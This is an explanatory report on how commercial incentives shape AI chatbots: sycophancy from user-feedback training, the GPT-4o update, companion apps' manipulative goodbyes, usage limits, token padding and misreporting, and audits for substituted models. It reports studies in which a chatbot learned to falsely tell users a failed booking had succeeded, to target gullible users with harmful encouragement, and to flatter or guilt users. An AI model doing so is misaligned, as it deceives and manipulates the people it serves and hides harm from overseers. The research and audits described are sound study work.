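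A provider trains a chatbot in stages. The model first learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and then to imitate good answers written by people or other models. In the last stage, called reinforcement learning, it writes answers to many prompts. Each answer gets a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the reward combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

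A company can learn which answers users like from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below them. It can also ask people to choose between pairs of answers and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) explains that if people tend to choose answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to give agreement itself a high score.

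Like the MOSAIC ad auction, training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. With the reward r(y) in place of the advertisers' valuations and β as the strength of the penalty, training pushes the probability of answer y from p₀(y) towards a value proportional to

p₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Suppose a user shows the model a weak business plan that it would have praised 20% of the time before training. Praise scores 0.1 higher than honest criticism on user approval and 0.1 lower on the other signals, and β is 0.02.

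| Weight of users' approval in the reward | Share of answers that praise the plan after training |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 3% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 70% | 65% |
| 100% | 97% |

The users in this example prefer praise only slightly, but a model trained on their approval alone would praise the plan almost every time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) formally explains how people's choices can bias the reward and make a model more agreeable, though it describes the earlier evidence for this as mostly observational.

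After training, a company can also select for approval by testing several finished versions of a model on its users and releasing the one they return to most often.

### What a model learned from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a company trains a chatbot on users' ratings. They started with a small, safety-trained model from Meta and had other models play the users and rate its replies. After each round, they trained the chatbot on the rated conversations.

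In one setting, the simulated users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use, and the chatbot learned to give it. In another, the chatbot had to book a ticket with a tool that didn't work. Users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

Most real people wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so the researchers repeated the first test with only 2% of the users written as gullible or overly dependent. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It scored no worse than the original model on standard tests of sycophancy.

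Two safeguards had mixed results. Adding safety examples made little difference, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings, but in the booking test the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and instead tried to talk users out of their trips, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

Williams and colleagues designed the users' preferences themselves, so they couldn't measure how often real people reward such behaviour. But their results show that a company can't rely on average scores to detect harm to a small group.

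### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users quickly complained that the updated model praised them excessively. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

The update combined changes to how OpenAI used feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. This would be like moving down the table in the example above. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

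None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. The update did well on those tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The user trial was unlikely to catch sycophancy, because OpenAI judged the trial partly by the same kind of ratings it had used to train the model. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions.

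*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gave a fuller account, based on the New York Times' interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. By April 2025, OpenAI paid close attention to how many people returned to ChatGPT each day or week. Four employees said users preferred the update, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees said this team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

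Withdrawing HH didn't end the sycophancy. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which also seemed to be among the recent updates Sam Altman had called too sycophantic. The company kept that version to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding.

### Lawsuits, growth targets and the end of GPT-4o

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their teenage son Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT for months. PolitiFact quoted one reply from court records in which the chatbot told him that his brother knew only part of him, while it had seen everything and was "still your friend". Adam died on April 11, two weeks before the HH update, so the update can't explain his death. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

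By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits, and the New York Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites an analysis that found high rates of sycophantic messages in chat logs from psychologically harmed users. Such cases can't show how many people would have had a crisis anyway, especially among hundreds of millions of users, but they do show that the model sometimes reinforced dangerous beliefs it should have questioned.

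The clearest evidence of commercial pressure comes from the months after GPT-4o. In August OpenAI made GPT-5 the default, a model that flattered less and pushed back more against delusions. Some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The goals he linked to included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A growth target makes a less agreeable model harder to defend inside the company, even if it doesn't require anyone to make the model flatter people.

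OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement". A spokesperson said the company tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. They often do, but the return rate counts people who came back for praise the same as people who came back for help.

OpenAI kept GPT-4o available after users protested, but retired it on February 13, 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used the model every day, and estimated their number at about 100,000. That estimate assumes ChatGPT had 100 million daily users, but the New York Times had reported hundreds of millions, so the true number may have been several times higher. Users protested again in the #Keep4o campaign. OpenAI's willingness to anger some of its most attached users is evidence against the idea that it puts engagement above everything else. But these users were a tiny share of the total, and keeping an old model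 running costs money.

### Why flattery gets good ratings

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had blamed the writer, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. Their 2025 preprint of the same title dates the GPT-4o version they tested to November 2024, so flattery was already common before OpenAI's April 2025 update.

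The researchers also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a critical version of GPT-4o. Those who got the flattering version felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the quality of its answers about 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. A company that trained its model on these ratings would make it more flattering.

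The critical chatbot, however, was instructed to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People might have liked a balanced adviser as much as the flattering one, so the experiment probably overstates what a company would lose by being honest. It also measured only whether participants said they would return, not whether they did.

### Companions that don't want users to leave

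Companion apps offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, so they have more reason than general assistants to encourage attachment. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp examined how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say it was leaving, 200 times on each app. They counted the replies that used guilt, curiosity or pressure to keep the user there.

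| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye | Carried ads at the time |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The audit's overall figure of 37% excludes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. Including it lowers the figure to 31%. The audit can't show whether the companies wanted these replies. Character.ai, for example, lets users create the characters, and some of the clinginess may come from those users.

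The tactics keep people talking. De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 Americans chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. When the chatbot replied with a polite farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average. When it hinted that it had one more thing to say, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages instead of 0.2. The additional 82 seconds is only about 9% of the original conversation, but an app could use the tactic every day.

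People stayed out of curiosity rather than enjoyment, and some of the clingier messages made them angry enough to answer back. In another experiment, manipulative goodbyes made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others. As with Pandora's ads, a company that measured only the immediate effect would overestimate the benefit.

General-purpose models can also encourage attachment. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 of them with 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of manipulative or harmful behaviour. AI judges found the targeted behaviour in 48% of cases on average. The rate was 77% for "user retention" (trying to build a friendship with the user) and 13% for sycophancy. These rates don't describe ordinary use, because the prompts invited the behaviour. The models also dated from 2024 or earlier and were tested without the instructions companies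 add in their own apps.

Llama 3 70B had the highest retention score, at 97%, although anyone can download and run it without becoming Meta's customer. This suggests a model can act like a friend even when its developer gains little from keeping the user.

### Flattery without a plan to raise revenue

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked for the origin of sycophancy in three small open models. The developers had published a copy of each model after every stage of training, and the researchers ran three sycophancy tests on each copy. Once the models had learned from example answers, but before any training on people's preferences, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

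A model can therefore become sycophantic by imitating agreeable text, even without any attempt to increase revenue. Yang and colleagues argue that this makes developers' choice of training data more important than users' taste for praise. But the two causes are hard to separate, because some of the example answers may come from older chatbots that had already learned to please people. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) also cites conflicting evidence from a study of 17 models, in which later training did increase sycophancy.

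The results also don't rule out that OpenAI's April update made its model more flattering. The three open models learned from fixed collections of preferences, whereas OpenAI added ratings from the users of a live product. A provider can start with a model that already flatters people and make it flatter them more by rewarding the replies they like.

### Ads, subscriptions and time spent

Longer conversations give a provider more places for ads, but they also cost more. If a short answer costs about a third of a cent, as the first section assumed, and an ad brings in the six cents per view that ChatGPT's first advertisers paid, longer conversations pay for themselves when about one extra answer in 17 carries an ad. OpenAI is far from that rate with most free users, who brought in an average of about eight cents each in August. Answering another 600 short questions a month would cost it about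 $2 per user.

With a flat subscription, extra questions only add to the provider's costs, but flattery can still be profitable if it persuades people to renew. Suppose a $20 plan costs $5 a month to serve and 10% of subscribers cancel each month. The average subscriber stays for ten months and brings in $150 after costs. If a more flattering model leads to 600 extra questions and raises the monthly cost to $7, the monthly profit falls from $15 to $13. The provider still earns more per subscriber if the monthly cancellation rate falls below about 8.7%.

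ChatGPT had no ads when OpenAI released HH, so the attention to return rates can't have come from selling ads. A company without ads can therefore still have the motive that Anthropic attributed to advertising. The companion apps also show no clear link between ads and manipulative goodbyes. Chai had ads but used such goodbyes less than half as often as ad-free Replika, though six apps are too few to settle whether ads make a difference.

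Time spent is also a poor measure of benefit. In a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 people used ChatGPT daily, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report this result without giving a cause, and people who were already lonely or distressed may have used ChatGPT more.

### Has sycophancy fallen?

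After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases that had behavioural problems, even if users liked those releases. GPT-5 was less validating, and psychiatrists who compared it with GPT-4o found it better at detecting mental health problems. That is an improvement in some of the most dangerous cases, but everyday flattery remains common.

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight recent models in conversations with a simulated user who kept pushing for agreement. The models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of these conversations, depending on the model, and five of the eight were sycophantic in roughly half or more. Nearly all the failures came after the first reply, so a test with a single question would have missed them. The rates are higher than in ordinary use because the researchers chose difficult scenarios.

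The results can't show whether sycophancy has fallen since GPT-4o, because the test didn't include older models. Comparing the results with scores from other tests wouldn't help, since small differences in method can affect the scores. For example, *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) notes that phrasing a user's claim as a question can substantially change how sycophantic a model appears.

Pulipaka and colleagues also changed the models' instructions. In one version they told the models to put accuracy first, and in another to be both honest and warm. They counted a reply as cold if it ignored or distorted what the user had shared, or overrode the user's choices.

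| Instructions | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold | GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra: cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Honesty and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

Providers could therefore reduce flattery a good deal without retraining their models or making them cold. The researchers adjusted the third set of instructions to do well on their own test, so it may work less well with real users. A provider could test it with some of its users and check months later whether they had received better advice, as well as whether they were still using the service.

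## Subscription tiers, usage limits and billing by the token

A provider that charges a flat fee earns the most from subscribers who rarely use the product. Suppose 100 people each pay $20 a month. Ninety of them cost $5 each to serve, and the other ten, who run agents for hours a day, cost $200 each. The average cost is $24.50, so the provider loses $4.50 per subscriber. If it limits the heavy users to $60 of computing each, the average cost falls to $10.50 and the provider makes $9.50 per subscriber.

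The provider could raise its price instead, but the light users, who are the profitable ones, would have the most reason to leave. A fee of $25 would cover the average cost only if everyone stayed. If half the light users left, the remaining 55 subscribers would cost about $40 each on average, and the provider would lose about $15 on each. A usage limit affects only the ten heavy users. Even with the limit, each of them costs three times the fee, and the light users make up the difference.

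A provider can also charge heavy users for what they use, or sell them a more expensive plan. AI companies have tried all of these since mid-2025, starting with coding tools, where agents made the gap between light and heavy users especially wide.

### From flat fees to metering

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, used to include 500 requests a month in its $20 plan. Fixing a typo counted the same as rewriting a program. In an explanation quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), Cursor said the hardest requests had come to cost about ten times as much as simple ones. On June 16, 2025, it began limiting how much computing subscribers used instead of how many requests they made, and introduced a $200 plan with 20 times the usage. Some users received unexpected charges, and Cursor apologised and offered full refunds for those made between June 16 and July 4. It explained that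 the $20 plan now included $20 worth of usage of leading models, at the prices developers pay per token. Usage stayed unlimited in the "Auto" setting, where Cursor picks the model and can therefore control the cost.

Anthropic added weekly limits to its Claude subscriptions on August 28, 2025, on top of limits that reset every five hours. It expected them to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. Anthropic said in its announcement that one user on a $200 plan had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage" (quoted in Willison (2025)). It told most subscribers to that plan to expect 240 to 480 hours a week of Sonnet 4, its mid-range model, and 24 to 40 hours of the stronger Opus 4 (VentureBeat). A week has 168 hours, so using even the lower Sonnet allowance requires running more than one copy at once. Subscribers to the $100 and $200 plans could buy more usage when they reached the limit (TechBriefly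 (2025)).

GitHub, a Microsoft-owned platform for storing and sharing code, announced on April 27, 2026, that it would bill for its coding assistant, Copilot, by the token from June 1. GitHub (2026) explained that under the old plans, a quick question and an agent session of several hours could cost the user the same. The basic plan still costs $10 a month and the next one $39, and each includes credits worth its monthly price at the models' list prices. Automatic code completion doesn't use any credits.

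On a $10 plan with $10 of credits, someone who uses $3 of credits still pays $10, and someone who uses $50 worth pays $50. Metering therefore ended the subsidy for heavy users without lowering anyone else's bill. GitHub also removed a fallback that let subscribers continue with a cheaper model after using up their requests. It called the old pricing "no longer sustainable" but didn't publish its costs, so outsiders can't tell whether the new prices do more than cover them.

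### What ChatGPT's plans cost

OpenAI still charges flat fees for ChatGPT but now sells many more plans. Neowin's *OpenAI debuts new $100 ChatGPT Pro plan for heavy users* lists the $8 price for Go, and OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists the Pro prices. Luna is the cheapest line of models, Sol is stronger, and Astra is the most powerful.

| Plan | Price per month | Ads | What it offers |
|---|---|---|---|
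| Free | $0 | Yes, where OpenAI sells them | Luna for chat |
| Go | $8 | Yes, where OpenAI sells them | Luna for chat |
| Plus | $20 | No | Sol for chat, Astra for longer tasks and coding |
| Pro 100 | $100 | No | More usage, and Astra in chat |
| Pro 200 | $200 | No | More usage than Pro 100 |
| Pro 500 | $500 | No | The most usage and the fastest version of Astra |

Free and Go users can send unlimited everyday text messages, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, but file uploads, images and voice have separate limits. OpenAI can afford to offer unlimited messages because it uses models that are cheap to run.

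A company can change what subscribers get without changing the price. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that in a month it would halve the $200 plan's allowance for Codex, its coding agent, and Work, its tool for longer office tasks. *‘A new renaissance of creativity’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI launched the $500 plan the same day. This looks like versioning, with OpenAI making the $200 plan worse to push people towards the $500 one.

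OpenAI gave another explanation for halving its allowance, which was measured in dollars at developer prices. It argued that cheaper models and the end of a five-hour limit would make up for the cut, according to *ChatGPT’s $200 Pro plan is finally coming back* (Keverenge, 2026). An earlier version of OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* attributed the cut to "our increasingly efficient models". If a model's price halves, half the dollars buy the same amount of work, but the subscriber gains nothing from the cheaper model because OpenAI keeps the whole saving.

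Subscribers knew about the cut in advance, and their objections led OpenAI to cancel it on October 29. *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits* (McNeal, 2026) reported that the limits on all three Pro plans would double. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the $100 and $500 plans got twice their previous allowance, but existing $200 subscribers only kept what they had.

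A month later OpenAI combined the allowances for chat and coding on its Plus, Pro and Business plans. It also changed how GPT-6.2 counts towards them, after one of its executives called the earlier method a "billing mistake". Users could reach their limits up to 40% faster after the change, according to TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’*. If each task uses 1.4 times as much of the allowance, the same plan covers about 29% less work. OpenAI doesn't publish the exact allowances, as McNeal noted, so subscribers can't easily check such changes or compare the plan with a rival's.

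### Cheaper models and scarce computing

The price of a given level of capability has fallen very quickly. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, the cheapest model that could match GPT-3.5 on a standard knowledge test cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024. OpenAI's 2026 price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna continued the trend. A subscriber who still pays $20 a month for ChatGPT therefore gets far more capable models than in 2023, even with tighter limits.

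But people now ask the models to do much more. In the first section's example, an agent's job cost over 600 times as much as a short question. If token prices fell to a tenth, that job would still cost more than 60 times what the short question used to. So token prices can fall while usage limits tighten, even if the provider's profit margin doesn't grow.

Providers also limit usage because they run short of computing power. OpenAI stopped selling new $200 subscriptions on September 10, 2026, after what Keverenge described as unprecedented demand for GPT-6 Astra, and resumed nearly three weeks later. Anthropic told subscribers in 2025 that people running Claude around the clock were affecting "system capacity for all". When chips are scarce, an extra hour of computing for a flat-fee subscriber may displace a customer who would have paid by the token, in which case the provider loses that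 revenue on top of the cost of electricity and hardware.

Turning away people who want to pay $200 a month is strong evidence that a company is short of chips, although it might also do so because it loses money on those customers. GitHub's explanation for restricting Copilot combines the two reasons. In April 2026 the company tightened limits and paused some Copilot sales to keep the service reliable, and promised to loosen the limits once it billed by use. Billing by use discourages people from using chips for work that isn't worth the price, although it doesn't add any chips.

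### GPT-5 and the model router

Model routing means automatically sending each request to a cheaper or a more expensive model. Suppose the cheap model costs 0.3 cents per answer, the expensive one, which reasons at length, costs 3 cents, and a fifth of questions need the expensive one. A perfect router brings the average to 0.84 cents, which is 72% less than using the expensive model for everything, and nobody gets a worse answer. If the router mistakenly sends half of the difficult questions to the cheap model, the average falls to 0.57 cents. A provider that charges a flat fee profits from such mistakes, at least until users notice.

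OpenAI made routing central to ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Users had previously picked from a list of models, which Sam Altman called a "very confusing mess". Now a router chose between faster, cheaper versions of GPT-5 and slower ones that were better at hard problems. The router malfunctioned at launch, and OpenAI had removed older models without warning (*GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*). *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that users complained about both the answers and their loss of control, and that some suspected OpenAI of deceiving them.

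OpenAI responded within days by repairing the router, raising usage limits and bringing back GPT-4o for paying users. It also let people choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" modes, as described in The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. By mid-2026 users could turn automatic switching between quick answers and longer reasoning on or off.

OpenAI never published how much the router saved, and the router may have raised costs at first. Altman wrote on X that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. Before GPT-5, most people had left the model menu on its default setting and never tried the stronger models, so the router was probably an improvement for them.

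On December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching to the reasoning model for Free and Go users. It wrote that this would "maximize choice", since they could still select "Thinking" themselves, but Gizmodo interpreted it as a way to cut costs. Altman's figures support that interpretation. According to him, fewer than 1% of free users had chosen a reasoning model on a typical day before the router, so OpenAI had good reason to expect that most would stay with the cheaper model. Default answers came faster but were worse for difficult questions. By late October 2026, their equivalent option, "Think", also ran on Luna, so selecting it no longer gave these users a stronger model.

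Paying users can also end up with a weaker model. When subscribers to the $200 plan use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT automatically switches them to GPT-5.6 with medium reasoning. OpenAI discloses this on its help pages, and many people would rather have a weaker model than none. The next section covers tests for undisclosed switches.

### When longer answers pay

Billing by the token reverses the incentive of a flat fee:

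profit from a flat plan = fee − (cost per token × tokens)

profit from metered use = (price per token − cost per token) × tokens

A metered provider can therefore profit from a model that gives needlessly long answers. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took four open-weight models and tested five ways a dishonest provider could lengthen their answers, from adding a hidden instruction to retraining the model. Every method made answers more than ten times as long on average, while accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points. The user's bill would be much larger, even though the token count would be accurate.

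Their test for padding works because a model already told to write at length doesn't write much more when told again. The auditor sends each question twice, once as it is and once with an instruction that encourages a longer answer. An honest service's answer might grow from 100 tokens to 1,000, while the answer from a service that pads might grow from 1,000 to 1,100. With 20 questions, the test flagged the service 85% of the time on average when the researchers varied the share of padded answers from none to all. It wrongly flagged an honest service less than 2% of the time on average.

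Chen and colleagues also tested 15 third-party services that resell access to GPT models and found signs of padding in seven. They stress that this doesn't prove intent. The finding is also tentative because six of the seven scored exactly at the threshold. None of the four services selling the old GPT-4o mini failed, but seven of the ten selling GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6 models did. Newer models may respond less to the instruction, and the researchers had measured false alarms only on open-weight models. But two services that both advertised GPT-5.6 Luna got very different scores, so the choice of model can't explain everything. Running the same test on OpenAI's own service could help distinguish padding from differences between models.

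### Who counts the tokens?

In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Ander Artola Velasco and colleagues showed that a provider can also overcharge without changing the answer. A model might write "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same word. The customer sees only the text and can't prove which split the model used.

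Competition can make this worse. Suppose a dishonest provider advertises a price per token 20% below its rival's and reports 25% more tokens. It earns as much per answer as its rival, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, but looks cheaper and wins customers.

One safeguard is to make providers publish the probability the model gave to each reported token, so that customers can challenge an implausible split of the text into tokens. Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest plausible split is computationally hard, but a provider can overcharge without finding it. Their simple algorithm divides some tokens and reports the new version only if it passes the plausibility check. On a small Llama model, it overcharged by up to 11.2% when the model could choose from a wide range of tokens, but by only 0.28% when the range was narrower. These overcharges are possible even with the safeguard, and could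 be much larger without it.

The researchers propose charging by the character, which customers can count for themselves. If a provider charges $10 per million tokens and a token averages four characters, it could charge $2.50 per million characters and earn about the same overall. Its margin would be lower on text that needs more tokens per character, such as text in some languages. Charging this way removes the incentive to misreport how text is split into tokens, but not the incentive to pad answers, because longer answers have more characters.

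It also doesn't easily work for reasoning the customer never sees. OpenAI and Google bill hidden reasoning as output, according to documentation quoted in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025). At the first section's hypothetical $5 per million output tokens, a 300-token answer with 3,000 tokens of hidden reasoning costs 1.65 cents, of which 0.15 cents is for the visible answer. If the provider reported 3,600 reasoning tokens instead, the bill would rise by 18% and the customer would see the same answer. Providers have a legitimate reason to hide the full reasoning, since rivals could use it to copy a model.

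Auditors can try to estimate the length of the hidden reasoning from the visible question and answer, but *Token Inflation* (2026) demonstrated weaknesses in three recent auditing methods. One of them predicts reasoning length, and a provider could fool it by rewriting its answers or supplying misleading training data.

None of these studies caught a major AI company misreporting tokens. The evidence of actual billing problems comes mostly from resellers. Chen and colleagues cite an audit that found bills off by as much as 62.8% at commercial gateways, which pass requests on to other companies' models. A large provider has more to lose from a scandal, and an employee could expose any misreporting. But subscribers apparently learned of OpenAI's "billing mistake", which seems to have been in their favour, only when the company corrected it.

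Customers can partly protect themselves by setting a spending limit, as GitHub lets businesses do, or by comparing the total cost of the same job at several providers instead of the price per token. A spending limit caps the loss but doesn't show whether a provider is overcharging. For customers to know that, providers would have to disclose how they produce answers and let outsiders verify it, for example through a cryptographic record of the model and instructions used.

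## Do AI products get worse after release?

Users have complained that almost every popular AI model got worse after its release. They often suspect the provider of cutting costs, and a provider that charges a flat fee has a motive to do so. But a provider can also damage its product by accident, and users can become harder to please while the product stays the same.

When users complained about Claude 3 in 2024, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied, in a comment that Willison quoted, that the company runs the model from a file that never changes. A model's parameters don't wear out, but they are only part of the product. The provider writes hidden instructions, sets how long the model reasons, filters requests and runs the software that turns the model's calculations into text. It can also offer a different model under the same product name.

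### What could explain a decline

| Possible cause | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| A cheaper model, or a compressed copy of the same one | Many answers differ statistically from those of a known copy of the model |
| A software fault | Trouble starts with an update, affects only some users or machines, and ends with a repair |
| A changed default or hidden instruction | Answers recover when the user restores the old setting or bypasses the app and sends the request straight to the model |
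| A new safety filter | Refusals increase on some topics, while accuracy elsewhere stays the same |
| Different or harder requests | The model still handles the user's old requests as well as before |
| Higher expectations | People give lower ratings to a model that hasn't changed |

People's requests change over time. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared models trained on older prompts with models trained on prompts from the period of the test. The older models lost to the newer ones more often as more months passed. A user who moves on from short scripts to whole programs may also see more failures because their requests have changed.

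### GPT-4 in the spring of 2023

The best-known study of such a decline, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on the same tasks. GPT-4 was then the stronger of the models behind ChatGPT.

| Task | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Said correctly whether a number is prime | 84% | 51% |
| Wrote code that ran and passed its tests as delivered | 52% | 10% |
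| Wrote code that passed once the researchers removed extra text | 52% | 70% |
| Answered medical exam questions correctly | 87% | 82% |
| Gave an opinion on survey questions | 98% | 22% |
| Answered questions that combine several facts | 1% | 38% |

The coding results show that a single score can mislead. The June version put formatting marks around its programs, which stopped them from running, but the programs were more often correct. On the survey, it had mostly stopped giving opinions, which a user might see as a safety improvement or as a nuisance. Over the same months, the cheaper GPT-3.5's score on prime numbers rose from 50% to 76%.

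The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a model can behave differently without having lost any ability. A model gets its abilities from a long, expensive stage of training that the provider doesn't repeat. Cheaper training afterwards adjusts which of those abilities the model shows in response to a given prompt.

The first version of the study tested only prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 numbers that weren't prime and found that the March and June versions both usually guessed without doing the calculation. The March version almost always guessed "prime", and the June version almost always guessed "not prime".

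Chen, Zaharia and Zou's revised study used equal numbers of primes and non-primes, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% in March to 51% in June. This result is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's. About four fifths of the non-primes in the revised study's range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so a model that checked only for those factors and called every other number prime would score about 91%. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with small factors, so that shortcut couldn't work in their test. The March version may therefore have done some useful checking on easy numbers that the June version no longer did.

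The June version didn't follow an instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer on this task shrank from 638 characters to four. Shorter answers use less computing, but they also brought in less money, because the researchers used OpenAI's API, the interface through which developers' software sends requests, and developers pay by the token. Zaharia confirmed that he and his co-authors weren't alleging that the model had been made worse deliberately. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the cause matters little to a developer whose product stops working, since a prompt that worked in March could fail in June even if the model still had the ability.

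### Checking which model a service runs

Outsiders can test for a secretly substituted model most easily when the original is open-weight, because they can download a genuine copy and compare the two. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight models, and they can cut costs by quantising a model, which means storing its parameters less precisely so that it needs less memory.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for such changes. They collected about ten answers to each prompt from the service and ten from a genuine copy. They then measured how alike the answers were by counting the positions at which two answers have the same character, and calculated

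discrepancy = similarity within the genuine answers + similarity within the service's answers − 2 × similarity between the two groups

Suppose two genuine answers match at 30% of positions on average, two of the service's answers at 34%, and a genuine answer and one of the service's at 29%. The discrepancy is 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.29 = 0.06. To find out whether chance could explain this, an auditor can shuffle all the answers into two random groups, recalculate the discrepancy, and repeat many times. If hardly any shuffle produces a discrepancy that high, the service is probably running something different.

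In trials with known changes, the test typically caught 77% of them. Gao and colleagues then used it to audit four of Meta's Llama models as sold by nine companies in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar. They tested 31 endpoints, each a single model sold by a single company, and 11 differed from the genuine model. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, while all of Microsoft's and Together AI's passed. Liang, a co-author, disclosed that he co-founded Together AI.

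A different model isn't necessarily worse. Differences in the answers' wording explained only about 39% of the differences in accuracy on a coding test. But the buyers had paid for a particular model, and only two of the nine companies disclosed any change that would affect its answers.

A dishonest service could also avoid detection. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that when a service used a quantised model for only a fifth of its answers, the test did no better than chance. A service could also recognise common benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model. Honest services can raise false alarms because they run different software. Even with randomness turned off, no service's answers exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the models.

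Benchmarks are a poor way to detect quantised models because quantisation can leave scores almost unchanged. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a test of general knowledge and 77.8% after quantisation. So the changes that are hardest to detect often do users the least harm, but not always. The much smaller Llama 3 8B fell from about 20% to 15% on a maths test. Cai and colleagues suggest running models on secure hardware that certifies which model it has loaded. In their trial, this cut the output of a busy server by less than 3%, but it works only if the provider agrees to use it.

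Later audits found more changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 endpoints over more than four months, using the probability the model gave a single token. The researchers identified 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, with 34 of the changes affecting open-weight models. Their method can't distinguish improvements from declines. Neither of the two companies they asked would give details, though one said it made changes regularly.

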